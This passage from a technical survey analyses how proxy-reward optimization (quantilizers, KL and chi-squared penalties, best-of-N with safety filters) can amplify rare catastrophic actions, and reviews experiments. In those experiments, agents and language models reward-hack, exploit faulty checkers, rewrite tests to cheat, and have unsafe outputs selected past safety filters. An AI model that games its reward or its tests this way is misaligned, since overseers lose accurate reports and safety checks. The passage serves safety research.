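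The guarantee holds because the imitator never gives an action more probability than the true demonstrator policy τ does, as long as τ is among the plausible models. Any policy's density ratios relative to τ are then no larger than its ratios relative to the imitator, so a policy within K nats of the imitator is also within K nats of τ. If the demonstrators never take an action, its probability under the imitator is zero, and no finite KL budget allows it. The same reasoning restores the quantilizer's cap of 1/q relative to τ. The probability that τ remains among the plausible models forever is at least 1 − α/w, where w is τ's initial weight, so setting α to a hundredth of w makes it at least 99%.

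The pessimistic imitator removes only the tail risk that imitation adds to the demonstrators' own. If the demonstrators occasionally take a catastrophic action, selection can still make that action more likely.

It also increases the minimum KL divergence between the imitator and a policy that always acts. If the minimums add up to 0.5, that divergence is at least 0.69 nats for a single decision. The trained agent must therefore be free to decline and ask for help. Cohen and colleagues prove that requests become rarer over time, in the sense that the sum of the cubes of the request probabilities is finite. This still permits an unlimited number of requests. If the probability at step t were 1/√t, the agent would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps.

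The proven limit on that sum is also extremely loose. For the travel agent, with equal starting weights and the experiment's α of 10⁻¹⁴, the formula gives about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the true value is at most the expected number of requests, about 487. The limit grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w, and Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better one exists. So a developer can't use the theory to predict how often a realistic system would interrupt people.

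The most serious obstacle is that the guarantee requires τ to be among the models from the start, and no model of a person is exactly right. The designers also need a rough idea of w to choose α, and nobody has a practical way to compute the imitator for anything like a language model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggests that a group of separately trained models might approximate the set of plausible models, but expresses reluctance to recommend this where catastrophe is possible, because the group might miss an important possibility.

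### Follow-up work and replies

Developers could already use a related method from *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025), which combines several existing models. The algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and tends to accept it only if enough of the other models give it a similar probability. After R rejected draws, it gives no answer. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the safest s models, where the designers choose s. For example, with three models, s = 2 and R = 10, if two of the models each produce an unsafe output one time in a million, the combination does so at most one time in 100,000, whatever the third model does.

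Kalai and colleagues tested the method on artificial distributions and image generation. For text, they warn that even harmless models may overlap on very few exact outputs. If the overlap, as the algorithm measures it, is 1%, the algorithm fails to return an answer within ten draws about 90% of the time. The guarantee also offers little protection if the models share a fault, which seems likely if they learned from much the same text and face the same unfamiliar situation.

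Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, keep the mentor but drop the imitator. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a terrible reward of −L. When something simple and unprecedented happens, the agent can't rule out that −L will follow, so its expected reward drops and a mentor takes over. This targets the same kind of event that enables the reward-seeking program. If an event E takes K(E) bits to describe and L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), where C is a constant, the agent will never be the first to trigger E. Each extra bit doubles the required L. The agent can't distinguish good unprecedented events from bad ones, so it also avoids being the first to trigger good ones. The agent is not computable, and Ebtekar and Cohen have not yet tested an approximation.

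*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses a simpler test of novelty. Its agent asks for help when the current state is too far from the states where it has already received help. The number of requests grows more slowly than the number of steps. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues propose a predictor that is not trained on reward and learns only to explain a fixed dataset, with a separate check that withholds dangerous answers.

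In the online discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objected that the plan works only until someone wants the AI to do what people can't. Another argued that rewards extend to new situations better than behaviour does, since a person can recognize a cure for malaria even if some of the steps towards it don't look like things a person might do. The paper partly concedes this, since it aims only for performance somewhat above human level. A policy that stays close to human behaviour can still select people's best ideas, but it will rarely find a cure that depends on steps nobody would take.

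Another suggestion in the discussion was to apply the KL penalty to summaries of the agent's behaviour as well as to individual tokens, since a conversation full of silence looks odd in summary. However, summarizing can't increase the KL divergence between two policies, so a penalty on summaries measured against the same imitator adds no constraint beyond a limit on the total KL divergence. It would help only if the designers had a better estimate of normal summaries than the imitator's. That may be feasible, because there are far fewer kinds of summary than kinds of text, and people can judge summaries directly.

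## Experiments in simulated environments, and what average reward hides

Simulators are convenient for testing quantilizers and divergence penalties because researchers can calculate the true reward and hide it from the agent. The published tests are good evidence about the everyday failures of a proxy score but much weaker evidence about rare catastrophes, mainly because they measure average reward.

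### Quantilizers in three games

Carey altered three standard tasks so that the agent's proxy score differed from its true performance.

| Task | Proxy score | True performance | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | Minus one for every time step before the finish | 901 |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Average forward lean | Time before falling plus distance covered | 3,835 |
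| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score minus a charge for trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

For each task, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy score, kept the top fraction q, and trained a network to imitate those. The baselines were a network that imitated all the demonstrations, equivalent to q = 1, and a reinforcement-learning agent that maximized the proxy score. The paper's text gives q values from 0.125 to 0.5, but its results chart shows 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The quantilizer results cover five training runs with different random seeds.

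The maximizers exploited the proxy in all three tasks. The Mountain Car agent parked on the right-hand hill and never finished, the Hopper robot leaned forward and fell over, and the Video Pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers had better true performance than the maximizers in every task, but they did not consistently beat plain imitation. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer was clearly better than the imitator, but larger values of q gave no substantial improvement. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers were somewhat worse than the imitator.

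This is nearly the reverse of what Carey's theorems would suggest. Only Video Pinball meets the conditions for a guarantee, because its hidden reward is never positive. Hopper has no guarantee, but people who leaned further forward also tended to hop further, so selecting for lean also selected for skill. Small samples may also have mattered, since at q = 0.01 the quantilizer would learn pinball from about four games.

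The tests can't show whether the p/q limit holds for a rare catastrophe. If one Hopper demonstration in a million were catastrophic, a set of 3,835 would have a 0.4% chance of containing one. If that demonstration ranked at the top, it would be among the roughly 38 that the 0.01-quantilizer keeps, making up 2.6% of its training data. Averaged over many data sets, the catastrophic share would be one in 10,000, which equals p/q. But in any one data set the share would be either zero or 2.6%. Carey had one data set per task, so repeating the training with five seeds adds no new chances to include a catastrophe. The imitating network can also do things that no demonstration contains, and the cap on density ratios doesn't cover those.

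### Penalizing actions or penalizing visits

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, tested KL and chi-squared penalties on a wider range of tasks. They define a reasonable proxy as one that is *r-correlated*, meaning that its correlation with the true reward is r, with r above zero, across the situations and actions the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

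Their five environments all fit this definition:

- In a traffic simulator, the proxy is the average speed of all cars and the true reward is based on commute time. An agent can raise the average speed by stopping on an on-ramp forever, so that highway traffic never has to let anyone merge.
- In a pandemic simulator, the agent sets lockdown rules, and the proxy leaves out their political cost.
- In a diabetes simulator, the agent gives insulin, and the proxy favours saving money over the patient's health.
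- In a small gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, but standing in a sprinkler makes every tomato look watered.
- In the language-model task, a reward model with 70 million parameters is the proxy, and one with 8 billion stands in for the true reward.

The penalties use either KL or chi-squared divergence, and they compare either the two policies' action choices in each situation or their *occupancy*, the share of time each policy spends in each situation. Small changes in action choices can add up to a large change in occupancy. For example, an agent that gives slightly less insulin at every step stays close to the base policy in its actions, while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty in a broad family that includes KL and chi-squared can guarantee an improvement in true reward if it compares only action choices.

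For chi-squared occupancy they do have a guarantee. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

The table gives the median true reward over five seeds. Higher is better. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Training method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
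| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states visited | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| Chi-squared on states visited | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
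| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward (the ideal) | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

The language-model column has no occupancy results because penalizing occupancy is the same as penalizing actions when each prompt gets a single reply. Without a penalty, the agents hacked the proxy in every environment. Penalizing occupancy helped most in the glucose task, where penalizing actions left the agent no better than the base policy. Chi-squared penalties did much better than KL penalties in the gridworld, but the advantage was small elsewhere, and the best pandemic result came from a KL penalty. The penalized results are for the best penalty weight, chosen using the true reward, which a designer would not normally have.

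Some failures don't show up in the medians. For KL on states visited in the traffic task, the median is −1.34, but the standard deviation across seeds is 22.6. That spread would be expected if four runs scored near the median and one scored about −58, the level of an agent with no penalty. Those five runs would average about −12.7, far worse than the base policy. Something similar happened in the language-model task. With the best KL weight, a judge model preferred the trained policy's answers to the base's 51.5% of the time in the median run, but only 11.9% of the time in the worst. With chi-squared, all five runs fell between 52% and 54%.

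One run in five is not rare, and the agent probably misbehaved most of the time in those runs. A policy that behaves well in almost every episode but very occasionally causes a disaster would be much harder to notice.

### Why a rare loss disappears from the average

Suppose a policy causes a loss of 1,000 once in 100,000 episodes, which lowers its average reward by 0.01. If researchers run 100 episodes for each of five seeds, 500 in all, they have a 99.5% chance of seeing no loss. If they do see a single loss, it lowers their measured average by 2, which is 200 times the true effect. If they report the median seed, even that loss probably won't show up in the result, because it affects only one seed.

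Suppose policy B earns 0.05 more than policy A in ordinary episodes but raises the rate of this loss from one in ten million to one in 100,000. Almost every study of this size would miss the hundredfold increase. B's exact average reward would still be 0.04 higher than A's, so a larger study that reported only averages would also rank B above A.

Evaluations of this size are still common. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models in text versions of the safety gridworlds and reported averages over 100 episodes from five seeds. These averages revealed a frequent failure in the tomato task, where GPT-5-mini had an observed reward of 13.3 but a hidden true reward of 3.4. However, 100 episodes are too few to distinguish a policy that never causes a catastrophe from one that does so once in 10,000 episodes.

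In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained simulated humanoids to stand and measured how often they fell. The median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so an evaluator picking starting positions at random would need more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one fall, which is more than the agent's entire training. Of 50 versions of the agent from different stages of training, 36 never fell during random testing, so random testing could not rank those 36.

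Uesato and colleagues did much better by training a network to predict falls from the mistakes of earlier, weaker versions of the agent. Testing the positions it rated most dangerous produced a fall after a median of 33 episodes. The method assumes that the final agent's failures are related to those of its predecessors, which might not hold for a scheme that only a capable agent can carry out. The experiments measured each agent's failure rate without comparing it to a base policy's, so the results don't include an amplification factor.

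Simulators are also limited to recording harms that someone has programmed into the true reward. In Hopper, for example, the worst an agent can do is fall over immediately.

### A high correlation with a disaster inside it

The definition from Laidlaw and colleagues allows the proxy and the true reward to differ by any amount in situations the base policy rarely reaches. For example, suppose the proxy score follows a standard normal distribution under the base policy. The true reward equals the proxy except in a region of probability one in a million, where the proxy is 5 and the true reward is −M.

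| Loss in the rare region, M | Exact correlation under the base |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.995 |
| 1,000 | 0.70 |
| 10,000 | 0.09 |

A loss of 100 standard deviations barely affects the correlation because the base distribution rarely incurs it. Larger losses lower the exact correlation, but a designer would have to estimate it from samples. A sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance of missing the region where the loss occurs, and the estimated correlation is then exactly 1 whatever M is.

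The guarantee works well here when given the exact numbers. With M = 100, a policy that enters the region 1% of the time has a proxy gain of 0.05 and a chi-squared divergence of about 100. The formula then allows true reward to fall by about 1.00 standard deviations, and the actual fall is 0.99. But a designer who has estimated r as 1 would calculate a guaranteed *gain* of 0.05 from the same formula. The recommended penalty weight would also be zero, since it is proportional to √(1 − r²). The theorem covers rare disasters, but the designer must already know about them to apply it.

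The divergence is also hard to estimate. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a *discriminator*, to estimate the density ratio, which is how much more often the new policy reaches each situation than the base does. To keep training stable, they limit how much any one estimate can change the reward, and they drop the top and bottom 1% of values when estimating the chi-squared divergence. A situation that the policy enters less than 1% of the time could therefore have a huge density ratio without affecting the estimated divergence.

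Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that policies trained with the earlier method still visited some situations that the base rarely or never reached. Training the discriminator more thoroughly reduced this. They also proposed a new objective, which trains the policy against the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation. The worst case is over reward functions, and each policy's score is still an average over episodes. When they calculate that score, they leave out trajectories containing situations the base never reached and report the share of such situations separately. They detected none in the pandemic and glucose tasks, but they caution that the discriminator may have missed rare events and leave the problem to future work.

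### How to test for amplification directly

An experimenter could measure the effect by planting a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe, such as a fixed nonsense reply from a language model. The experimenter would make the base policy give that reply with a known probability p, leave the policy otherwise unchanged, and assign the reply a proxy score that puts it at a chosen rank. They would then vary q or β, measure how often the selected policy gives the reply, and divide that frequency by p.

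The formulas in earlier sections give precise predictions. The table assumes that p is 1 in 10,000 and that the scores of ordinary replies follow a standard normal distribution.

| Planted reply's score | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | KL penalty, β = 1 | KL penalty, β = 0.5 | KL penalty, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (top 0.003%) | 10 | 100 | 33 | 390 | 2,300 |
| 2 (top 2.3%) | 10 | 0 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 1.0 |
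| 0 (middle) | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.0003 |

The middle row would be a particularly good check because, as the KL penalty weakens, the planted reply should first become more common and then return to its base rate as better-scoring replies displace it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an equivalent rule, that the amplification factor exceeds 1 exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated, under the base, with the weight exp(U/β).

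With 100,000 samples per setting, a factor of 100 would produce about 1,000 planted replies and a factor of 1 would produce about ten. Repeating the test at several values of p would show whether the results scale as predicted. This matters because nobody could run the test directly with p at one in a billion.

If the experimenter selects replies by exact reweighting, the results should match the table almost by definition, so this version mainly checks the code. Reinforcement learning is more informative because it can only reinforce replies it samples. If training draws 100,000 replies from a policy that stays near the base, a reply with p = one in 10,000 will appear about ten times, but one with p = one in a million has only about a 10% chance of appearing. Most runs might then show no amplification, and a few an enormous amount. The experimenter would need many runs and should report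 the catastrophe rate in each, since a median would hide the few with enormous amplification.

### The nearest existing experiments

A limited search, including work from 2025 and 2026, found no published study that plants an action with a known base rate, sets its rank, and compares the amplification with these formulas, though some recent experiments plant bad behaviour and then apply reinforcement learning.

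In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model learned to exploit a faulty checker before reward training began. Across five seeds, reward training raised the share of answers that exploited the checker from 56.2% to 97.8%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Behaviour that starts at 56.2% can become at most 1.8 times as common, so the experiment provides little information about rare actions.

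*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied cheating that was much rarer at the start. The models solved arithmetic puzzles by editing a program and could cheat by rewriting either the puzzle or the test that checked it. The researchers first trained them on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, of which 1.2% cheated. The models still cheated close to 0% of the time after this training. Reward training then raised the cheating rate above 96% in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, but the rate stayed near zero in Llama3.1-8B, which had been trained on the same examples.

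Another experiment varied the share of cheating examples in a fixed set of 2,000. With 5%, one small model levelled off at a cheating rate of about 19% and another at about 40%. With 10% or 20%, both reached between 45% and 52%. A third model reached about 80% at every share, but more slowly with fewer cheating examples.

These percentages describe the training data, but the formulas use p, the probability that the model itself cheats just before reward training. A value given only as "close to zero" is too imprecise to calculate an amplification factor. Still, one result suggests that the formulas can underestimate cheating in trained networks. A correct solution and a successful cheat both pass the test and earn the same main reward. On any given puzzle, the exact KL-regularized optimum would multiply the probabilities of both by the same factor, and since no answer earns more, correct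 solutions could not become less common. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, however, some models switched from correct solutions to cheating. The training also included a small reward for formatting, which might have favoured cheating slightly. A likelier explanation is that a network doesn't learn each puzzle separately, so a cheat that earns reward on puzzles it can't solve spreads to puzzles it can.

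## Keeping the best of many samples

Best-of-N can return a response only if it appears among the N draws from the base distribution γ, which happens with probability at most N times the response's probability under γ. The density ratio of best-of-N to γ therefore never exceeds N, as *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) also proves. A quantilizer with q = 1/N has the same cap.

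By the same reasoning, best-of-N cannot return a catastrophe without drawing at least one, so

catastrophe rate ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If each sample from the base distribution has probability p of being catastrophic, the highest-scoring of N independent samples is catastrophic with probability at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. The probability reaches this maximum when every catastrophic response outscores every harmless one. For p = one in a million, the maximum is about one in 10,000 at N = 100 and 63% at N = one million. A quantilizer that samples from the top 1/N of the base distribution has a limit of Np, which is 100% at N = one million.

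The two methods differ more in how they treat responses below the very top. If a response outscores a share u of γ and ties are negligible, best-of-N makes it N·uᴺ⁻¹ times as likely as it is under γ. Gui and colleagues use this weighting to calculate the quality of the selected answer.

| Share of γ that the catastrophe outscores | Amplification, best-of-100 | Amplification, 0.01-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
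| 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 99.5% | 61 | 100 |
| 98% | 13.5 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.6 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.003 | 0 |

Best-of-100 amplifies any catastrophe in the top 4.5% of γ, whereas the quantilizer amplifies only those in the top 1%. Best-of-100 amplifies actions just inside the quantilizer's cut-off less than the quantilizer does, but it also amplifies actions just outside the cut-off, which the quantilizer excludes.

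The table assumes that the same response rarely turns up twice among the draws. *BOND* (2024) derives the exact distribution for the general case, which amounts to

π(a) = F≤(a)ᴺ − F<(a)ᴺ,

where F≤(a) is the probability that one draw scores no higher than a, and F<(a) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Repeats also affect the KL divergence. Many papers treated log N − (N − 1)/N as its exact value until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, showed that it is only an upper bound. The gap can be huge. If γ has just two responses, and the harmful one has a probability of one in a million and the higher score, best-of-100 makes it almost 100 times as likely. The formula gives 3.6 nats, but the true divergence is 0.00036.

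### A safety filter before the ranking

Developers often use a safety model to filter out some responses before ranking the rest. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyse what happens when the filter makes mistakes. They call it *safety hacking* when the system returns an unsafe response that passed the filter. The filter lets some unsafe responses through, and the ranking may then favour them.

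Their bounds compare how much probability safe and unsafe responses have at high scores. Pick any threshold on the proxy score. Let S be the probability that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and scores above the threshold, and let H be the same probability for an unsafe draw. The chance of returning an unsafe response is then at least

(1 − S)ᴺ − (1 − S − H)ᴺ.

This is the probability that no safe draw clears the threshold and at least one unsafe draw does, in which case an unsafe response must win. The chance is also at most

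1 − (1 − H)ᴺ + (1 − H − S)ᴺ,

because a safe response must win whenever some safe draw clears the threshold and no unsafe draw does. Both bounds hold at every threshold, so one can use whichever threshold makes each bound tightest.

Suppose 1% of γ consists of unsafe responses that pass the filter and outscore every safe one. With the threshold at the highest safe score, S is 0 and H is 0.01. The lower bound is then 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which is 63% at N = 100 and 99% at N = 500.

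The groups don't have to separate so cleanly. If the N draws contain, on average, at most 0.1 safe responses and at least 3 unsafe ones above some threshold, the chance of returning an unsafe response is at least 85%. This chance approaches 100% as N grows if a threshold can be chosen for each N so that the expected number of safe draws above it shrinks to zero while the expected number of unsafe draws above it grows without limit. This is possible when the scoring errors are bell-shaped and wider for unsafe responses and the true rewards are bounded, even if the unsafe responses are worse on average.

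Small average errors don't prevent the failure either. Wachi and colleagues construct a case with two responses, a safe one and an unsafe one of probability ε. The filter passes both, and the reward model scores the unsafe one very slightly higher. Best-of-N then returns the unsafe response with probability

1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ,

which is the ceiling from the start of this section with p = ε. The root-mean-square errors of the filter and the reward model are both proportional to √ε. For ε = one in a million and a filter that passes anything rated at least 0.95 safe, the filter's error is about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the reward model's can be smaller still. Three million draws nevertheless return the unsafe response 95% of the time.

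However, the number of draws needed grows in proportion to 1/ε. At N = 256, the same unsafe response appears in at most 0.026% of answers. Certainty in the limit of large N is therefore a poor guide to the risk at practical values of N, especially if the unsafe responses are very rare.

### A toy case and its controls

Wachi and colleagues first tested the mechanism with artificial responses of three kinds.

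| Kind of response | Share of draws | Passes the filter | True reward | Standard deviation of scoring error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 39% | Yes | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Unsafe, missed by the filter | 1% | Yes | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Unsafe, caught by the filter | 60% | No | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Unsafe responses make up 2.5% of those that pass the filter. In the simulation, as the number of samples N rose from 1 to 8,192, the share of selected answers that were unsafe rose from 2.3% to 99.96%, and their average true reward fell from 0.786 to 0.200. At the largest N, about 3,200 safe responses and 80 unsafe ones pass the filter. The top score is about 1.5 among the safe responses and about 2.6 among the unsafe ones, so an unsafe response is usually selected.

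The controls support this explanation. When the selector picked at random from the responses that passed the filter, the unsafe rate stayed near its starting value, so drawing more unsafe responses was not the cause. When the unsafe responses had the same small scoring error as the safe ones, the rate fell to zero by N = 32. With an intermediate error of 0.6, the rate was 70% at N = 8,192.

The researchers also tried a sampler that limits the chi-squared divergence from the filtered distribution. It clips each score to a fixed range, gives each response a weight that increases linearly with its score above a cutoff, and draws one at random using those weights. Its unsafe rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% at every N with a penalty weight of 1, but reached 15% with a penalty weight of 0.02.

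The chi-squared guarantee that Wachi and colleagues state for this sampler is looser than necessary. Their proof also shows that no response becomes more than 1 + (score range)/β times as likely as it was in the filtered distribution. A quantilizer has the same kind of cap. In the toy case with β = 1, the cap is 5. If one in a million responses from the filtered distribution were unsafe, this cap would limit the unsafe rate to five in a million, while the chi-squared bound would allow about 2,000 in a million.

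### One pool of responses, two reward models

For the test on a real language model, Wachi and colleagues took 714 harmful requests from three public collections and drew 256 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, as the filter, and a different classifier, from the HarmBench project, to judge whether the selected response was unsafe. They then ranked the same responses with two reward models, Beaver and Skywork.

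At N = 1, where there is nothing to rank, 9.1% of the answers that passed the filter were unsafe. At N = 256, the share was 13.4% with Beaver and 6.8% with Skywork.

The researchers split the unsafe answers into two mutually exclusive cases. In *exposure*, every response that passes the filter is unsafe, so any ranking would return an unsafe one. (This is narrower than the earlier use of the word for risk that adds up over repeated decisions.) In *competition*, safe responses also pass the filter, but an unsafe one scores highest.

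| Ranking, N = 256 | Unsafe answers | From exposure | From competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Skywork | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding. At N = 1, all 9.1% is exposure, because competition needs at least two responses. With more draws, some safe response is likely to pass, which nearly eliminates exposure, and competition then determines the result. Among the responses that passed the filter, more of the highest scores went to unsafe ones under Beaver and to safe ones under Skywork. The responses, filter decisions and safety labels were the same for both, so the difference must come from the ranking.

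This also explains the mixed results of the chi-squared-limited sampler. Under Beaver, its unsafe rate stayed closer to the starting rate than best-of-N's did, which made it safer. Under Skywork, it returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for best-of-N. The chi-squared inequality derived earlier limits how far the unsafe rate can move in either direction. A designer who doesn't know whether the reward model will improve or worsen safety therefore gets protection against the worst case but gives up some safety in the good case.

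When ShieldGemma replaced Llama Guard as the filter, the split was similar but the total rose less with Beaver, from 12.1% to 14.8% (standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points). Exposure fell from 12.1% to 1.0%, and competition rose from 0% to 13.8%. This agrees with the proposed mechanism but is weak evidence that the total rose.

The experiment demonstrates amplification of a fairly common harm. With Beaver, 256 draws made unsafe answers only about 1.5 times as common. That is far below the cap of 256, though a harm that starts at 9.1% can become at most 11 times as common. The test pool of about 183,000 responses had only a 17% chance of containing a one-in-a-million response. The labels also come from a classifier, which may make mistakes on responses that the reward model scores highly. The theory covers only independent draws that the system filters once. Wachi and colleagues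 suspect that searches that use earlier scores to guide later draws could amplify filter errors more, but they did not test this.

### When the trend reverses

A short test can miss the eventual direction of best-of-N. In the competition between right and wrong answers that Yano and colleagues describe, going from one draw to two improves accuracy if a right answer usually outscores a wrong one, but at very large N the group whose scores extend further upwards wins. In the case described earlier, where scores follow bell curves and wrong answers average lower but vary more, the turning point is near

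N* = exp((μ_R − μ_W)² / (2(σ_W − σ_R)²)),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for right (R) and wrong (W) answers.

Yano and colleagues checked the pattern on 2,878 problem-model pairs, with 10,000 responses for each pair. In 70.8% of cases, right answers scored higher on average but their scores varied less. The turning point, N*, varies greatly. Putting their average figures for one Skywork reward model into the formula gives an N* of about 125 for a set of school mathematics problems and about 25,000 for a harder set, both answered by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A developer who tested the harder set only up to N = 1,000 might see steady improvement and have no warning of the reversal.

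Average accuracy across problems can also rise while accuracy on some of them falls. With the same reward model, as N increased from 32 to 8,192, accuracy over all the problems rose from 33.5% to 39.5%, but accuracy on the subset where reward hacking occurred fell from 15.7% to 4.9%.

The paper proposes a stopping rule that works without knowing which answers are correct. The rule fits two bell curves to the scores drawn so far, assumes that the one with the higher mean represents correct answers, and stops once it estimates that the number of draws has passed N*. This raised final accuracy on the hacked subset from 4.9% to 8.6%, and overall it saved 28% of the draws with almost no loss of accuracy. The rule does not protect against a very rare catastrophe, because a catastrophe that has not yet been drawn adds no scores to the fit.

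Best-of-N also has to draw a rare catastrophe before it can select it, which slows the reversal. In the earlier example, catastrophes have a base rate of one in a million, average one unit below harmless actions, and have a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1. Best-of-10 returns about 40% fewer catastrophes than the base, best-of-1,000 about three times as many, and best-of-a-million about 56 times as many. That last rate is still only about one in 18,000, while the KL-regularized policy reached 4% at β = 0.2.

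### Choosing a robot's next movement

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied selection for a simulated robot arm. At each decision, the robot's policy used camera images and written instructions to propose up to 75 short sequences of movements. A verifier simulated each sequence for five control steps, scored it separately for safety and progress, and picked the one with the highest total. The researchers ran 60 tasks, including handing objects to a person and avoiding obstacles, ten times each per setting.

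They deliberately introduced three kinds of error into the verifier. One added noise of about 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects. The other two made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. The robot acted in an accurate simulator throughout.

| Selection | Task completed safely | Some safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate, no selection | 43.8% | 10.3% |
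| Best of 75, faulty verifiers (average of three) | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Best of 75, accurate verifier | 49.8% | 4.5% |

Over all tasks, selection with a faulty verifier slightly reduced violations, though by much less than selection with an accurate one. In some groups of tasks, violations increased with N. In the hardest human-safety tasks with an over-responsive simulated arm, they rose from 5 of 50 episodes (10%) at N = 30 to 9 of 50 (18%) at N = 75. In a banana-placing task, they rose from 4 of 10 episodes at N = 5 to 8 of 10 at N = 50. Khattar and colleagues picked these examples after seeing the results, and some groups would get worse by chance. When they increased the repetitions to 18 per task, violations in the human-safety group still rose, from 13% to 20%.

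Their analysis of individual decisions gives more direct evidence about the mechanism. The verifier can choose an unsafe movement because it predicts a violation but gives progress more weight, or because it misses the violation. To isolate the misses, the researchers removed every candidate with a predicted violation and then picked the one with the most predicted progress. With noisy positions, this rule chose an unsafe movement in 95 decisions at N = 5 and 161 at N = 75.

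Part of that increase may be an artefact of which decisions the researchers counted. At N = 5, they left out 268 decisions where no candidate looked safe, but at N = 75 they left out none. The added decisions are probably among the most dangerous, and they are numerous enough to account for all 66 extra unsafe choices. The two errors in the arm's response provide cleaner evidence because the number of decisions was nearly the same at each N. Under the original weighted scoring, missed violations rose from 17 to 50 for one error and from 16 to 42 for the other as N grew.

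Risk also accumulates differently in the robot study than in a single best-of-N answer. An episode has up to 40 decisions, and the cap of 75 on the density ratio applies to each one separately. A harmful sequence of movements can therefore become much more than 75 times as likely, as with the stepwise quantilizer.

Choosing a sample at random with a preference for high scores, instead of always taking the top-scoring one, reduced violations modestly. The best setting, which differed in each case, lowered violations from 7.8% to 5.2% with the under-responsive arm, from 9.5% to 7.2% with the over-responsive arm, and from 9.8% to 8.2% with noisy positions. Refitting the weights on safety and progress gave mixed results. With noisy positions, the fitted weight on safety was zero, and violations rose slightly.

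### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

Another approach lowers the scores of responses on which the reward model may be unreliable. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network predicts poorly on unusual responses, so they use its error to measure how unfamiliar a response is. They subtract a multiple of this error from the proxy score and keep the response with the highest result.

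They drew up to 512 responses per problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and trained the predictor only on the model's answers to GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The table gives accuracy at N = 512.

| Ranking | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Familiarity alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

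On GSM8K, accuracy using the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% as more samples were drawn, so the penalty prevented most of that loss. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model worked best, which suggests that its high scores had become misleading.

Yu and colleagues tested only whether answers were correct, though they expect the results to carry over to safety. Like a KL limit, the penalty should work better against optimized gibberish than against a harmful plan in ordinary language. Such a plan can be very rare under γ without having unusual features. One of their examples suggests that the penalty partly detects formatting. A long wrong answer that ignored the required format ranked first of 1,000 under the reward model and 996th after the penalty. If so, a harmful answer in the right format might lose few points.

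### What filtering the base can repair

A filter changes the distribution from which selection starts. If it lets through a share m of catastrophic responses, a single draw is a catastrophe that passes with probability p·m, and best-of-N with this filter returns one at most

1 − (1 − p·m)ᴺ

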